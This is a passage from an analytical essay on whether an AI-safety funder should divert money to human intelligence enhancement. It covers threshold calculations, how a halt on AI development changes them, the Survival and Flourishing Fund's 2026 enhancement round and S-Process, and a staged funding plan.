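The break-even rule measures how much research gets done. On the threshold view, the funder should compare chances of success instead.

Let *s* be the chance that unaided researchers find a way to make superintelligence safe. If that chance is proportional to the work they do, diverting a tenth of it costs 0.1 × *s*. Enhancement helps only if the unaided researchers would have failed, the enhanced ones arrive in time, the method works, and the enhanced people then succeed. With a 10% chance of arriving in time and 30% for each of the last two steps, it adds

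(1 − *s*) × 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.009 × (1 − *s*)

This is larger than 0.1 × *s* only if *s* is below about 8%. Someone who gives present researchers a 1% chance of success should divert the tenth, expecting it to raise the overall chance by 0.8 percentage points. For someone who gives present researchers a 20% chance, diverting the tenth lowers the overall chance by 1.3 points, and at 50% it lowers it by 4.6 points.

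The other inputs also matter, but less than *s*. The next table shows how changing each one alone affects the value of *s* below which enhancement is worth funding.

| Input | Base value | Pessimistic value | Optimistic value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enhanced people arrive in time | 10% | 3%: pays if *s* is below 2.6% | 34%: below 23% |
| The method works | 30% | 10%: below 2.9% | 60%: below 15% |
| Enhanced people succeed | 30% | 5%: below 1.5% | 80%: below 19% |

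The optimistic 34% is Toby Ord's estimate of the chance that the deadline falls after 2050. Nobody has a comparable forecast for the last row, because it concerns people who have never existed.

Three of the simplifications matter enough to check, and one of them favours ordinary research. If success grows with the square root of the work done, losing a tenth of the work reduces *s* by only about 5% of its value, and enhancement is worth funding as long as *s* is below 15%.

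The assumption that unaided researchers are equally likely to succeed whether the deadline is early or late favours enhancement. Enhanced people arrive in time only if the deadline is late, but a late deadline also gives unaided researchers decades to succeed. If their chance of success is 5% overall but 30% when the deadline is late, enhancement adds 0.7 × 0.009, or about 0.6 percentage points, instead of nearly 0.9, and the cut-off falls to roughly 6%.

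The most serious one is that the calculation assumes the diverted tenth pays for the whole enhancement programme. A tenth of the entire technical field would be about 73 people, costing about $15 million a year, or roughly $150 million over ten years. Benson-Tilsen guesses that strong reprogenetics would need $200 million to $1 billion. If enhancement gets credit only for the share that the money covers, the cut-off drops from 8% to between about 1% and 6%. The result is the same for a single team, because its share of the field's research and its share of the programme's cost shrink together. Early money could deserve more credit if it led others to pay for the rest.

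Confidence in the threshold view therefore doesn't justify the tenth on its own. Most people would consider a funder who gives present researchers a 10% chance very pessimistic, but on the base figures even that funder should leave the money in safety research.

### What a halt changes

On the threshold view, a halt raises the chance that enhanced people arrive in time. A one in ten chance of a long enough halt raises that chance from 10% to 19% (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1), and enhancement is then worth funding if *s* is below 15%. If a long enough halt were already in force, enhancement would be worth funding if *s* were below 47%. But *s* would also rise during a halt, and how much would depend on whether unaided researchers lack time or ability.

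The length of the halt matters a great deal to a funder who simply counts researcher-years. The table assumes that a halt begins now and delays all three possible deadlines by its full length.

| Halt | Required gain, 6-month delay | 10-year delay | 25-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5% | 10% | 30% |
| 20 years | 0.2% | 5% | 36% |
| 40 years | 0.1% | 2.5% | 10% |

A 20-year halt makes the slowest method look worse. The most likely deadline moves from three years to 23, so the team pays for 23 years of work and runs out of time two years before the first results. Someone who funds slow enhancement because they expect a halt needs to expect one longer than 20 years, or a way to extend it.

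### How one fund divided its money

The Survival and Flourishing Fund made a real allocation of this kind in 2026, when it devoted one of its funding rounds to "human self-enhancement and empowerment". The fund organises applications and evaluations for donors, chiefly Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype and an early investor in Anthropic. Charities and companies could apply with technical research on enhancement or philosophical research on how people should use it. The announcement described enhancement, especially of intelligence, as a way for humans to keep pace with AI.

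The fund planned to give $2–4 million in this round, a tenth of the $20–40 million planned for the year and the same share as in the example of the 20-person team. *SFF-2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* divides the rest into $14–28 million for the main round and $2–4 million each for climate change and animal welfare.

The main round then grew to $63.64 million, more than twice the top of its range. Many of its grants include money from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, while the announcement named only Tallinn as the funder of the enhancement round. If the enhancement round kept to its plan, it would equal only 3 to 6% of the main round. It may well exceed the plan, since most of the fund's rounds have. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*, a 2024 round for hardware that could enforce rules on the use of AI chips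 distributed $4.1 million, slightly above the planned $1–4 million.

Some individual grants in the main round were as large as the whole enhancement budget. According to the fund's list of grants, Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, received about $3.7 million and METR about $2.2 million, including pledges to match other people's donations. The Center for Applied Rationality, which runs the reasoning workshops, received $5,000.

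*SFF 2025 funding by cause area* estimates that AI received $29.4 million of the $34.2 million given the year before. But the 2025 round also gave $667,000 to Ovelle Bio, a start-up trying to grow human eggs from stem cells, so some money was going to work on a central obstacle to repeated embryo selection before enhancement had its own round.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund decides grant amounts through what it calls the S-Process, short for "simulation process". Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* explains how the process worked in 2025.

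1. Evaluators, called Recommenders, each estimate how much good an extra dollar would do at every applicant, and how quickly that value falls as the applicant gets more money.
2. They discuss the applications and revise their estimates.
3. The donor makes similar estimates of how much money to entrust to each Recommender's judgement.
4. Software combines all the estimates and works out the grants.
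5. The donor can adjust the final amounts.

Suppose a Recommender thinks a laboratory would make excellent use of $50,000 for a first experiment, but poor use of any more. The laboratory gets $50,000, and the next dollar goes to whichever applicant can now use it best. A funder with a single team could apply the same reasoning to the diverted tenth. The first $50,000 spent on enhancement might be worth more than another quarter of a researcher, even if the last $50,000 is worth much less.

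The evaluators' time is the weak point. *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, 2026) describes his experience as a Recommender in the 2026 main round. The fund expected each Recommender to spend about 30 hours on more than 200 applications, or about nine minutes each. Mowshowitz has consistently spent longer, sometimes several times as long, and still felt short of time. The enhancement round had its own Recommenders and probably far fewer applicants, but people who know AI best need longer to judge reproductive biology.

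The fund expected to announce the enhancement grants by the end of November 2026 and to pay them by the end of March 2027. As of 21 November, its public list marked no grants as coming from that round. The awards will show whether the Recommenders preferred small studies or larger grants to a few laboratories. By default, recipients must release their results under open licences, so people building more powerful AI can use them too.

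Tallinn's other spending is fairly consistent with this calculation. Shapira (2026), in *URGENT — Someone Is Funding YOU To Help Lower P(Doom) Right Now!*, names the risk of extinction from AI as Tallinn's first priority. Tallinn warned in December that humanity could face extinction within years and called for a moratorium on developing the most advanced models, according to International Business Times' *Control AI Or Risk 'Extinction In The Next Few Years'* (2026). Someone with such a short timeline can expect little from slow enhancement unless a halt comes first. Tallinn also gave about $1 million to PauseAI Global, which campaigns for a halt.

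### A staged plan

A funder who can stop early can find out whether a method works without risking its whole cost. The ten-year method in the earlier example had an uncertain deadline and a one in five chance of working. If a one-year study could reliably show whether it will work, the team would abandon it after a year in four cases out of five. The expected time spent paying would fall from 5.1 years to 1.8, and the method, if it worked, would need to raise output by 18% instead of 51%. Real studies are less reliable, but even a partly informative one saves a lot.

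The plan below is for the 20-person team, which costs about $4 million a year. The amounts and cut-offs are again illustrative.

| Stage | Spending limit | What the money buys | Results that release more | Results that stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First month | A few days of the team's time | An hour of forecasting training, and checks on what the team lacks | Reviewers all miss the same flaws | Experiments are waiting only for chips or staff |
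| Next six months | $50,000, mostly staff time | A blind trial of one quick method, and a test of a larger AI allowance | The gain exceeds the running cost, even at the low end of the likely range | No clear gain by the end date |
| Years 1 to 3 | $100,000 a year | Part of the cost of outside studies on adult gene editing and embryo scores | Edits in adult mice keep at least half the effect they have at conception, or other donors commit most of a programme's cost | Edits in adults keep less than a tenth of the effect, and no other donor appears |
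| From year 3 | $400,000 a year | Work on one obstacle, such as the chemical marks on laboratory-grown eggs | The laboratory meets its yearly target | It misses the target twice, or the other donors leave |

The six-month trial is worth running even if it will probably fail. It takes about a quarter of a researcher-year. With the uncertain deadline, the team can expect 192 researcher-years after the trial ends, so an expected gain of 0.13% over that period would make up for the time spent. A one in ten chance of finding something that adds 2% is enough.

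If the checks in the first month show that experiments are waiting for computing power, the funder should buy computing power and skip the trial. If the trial goes ahead and shows a clear gain, the funder should pay to use the same method across the whole team, and perhaps to repeat the trial with a harder task. That result wouldn't be a reason to fund genetics, because the trial doesn't test whether embryo selection or gene editing will work.

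The funder should also make separate decisions about the outside studies. Good results in adult mice would support only adult gene editing. More accurate embryo scores wouldn't make the children grow up sooner, so the funder should also ask for evidence about the deadline or a halt before paying for more work on embryos.

Before releasing the full tenth, the funder should ask several people who disagree about AI risk to write down their value of *s* without seeing one another's answers. If most of them put it above 6%, the money should stay in safety research, unless a long halt is in force or has become much more likely. If they put it at 1% or less, the funder still has to check that enough other money is coming.

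Events outside the trials can also change the spending. Once AI systems do most research better than people, the funder should keep funding only the methods that improve judgement. If capabilities researchers adopt a method faster than safety researchers do, the funder should stop paying to improve it. If governments agree to a long halt after the funder has given up on the slow methods, the funder should reconsider that decision.
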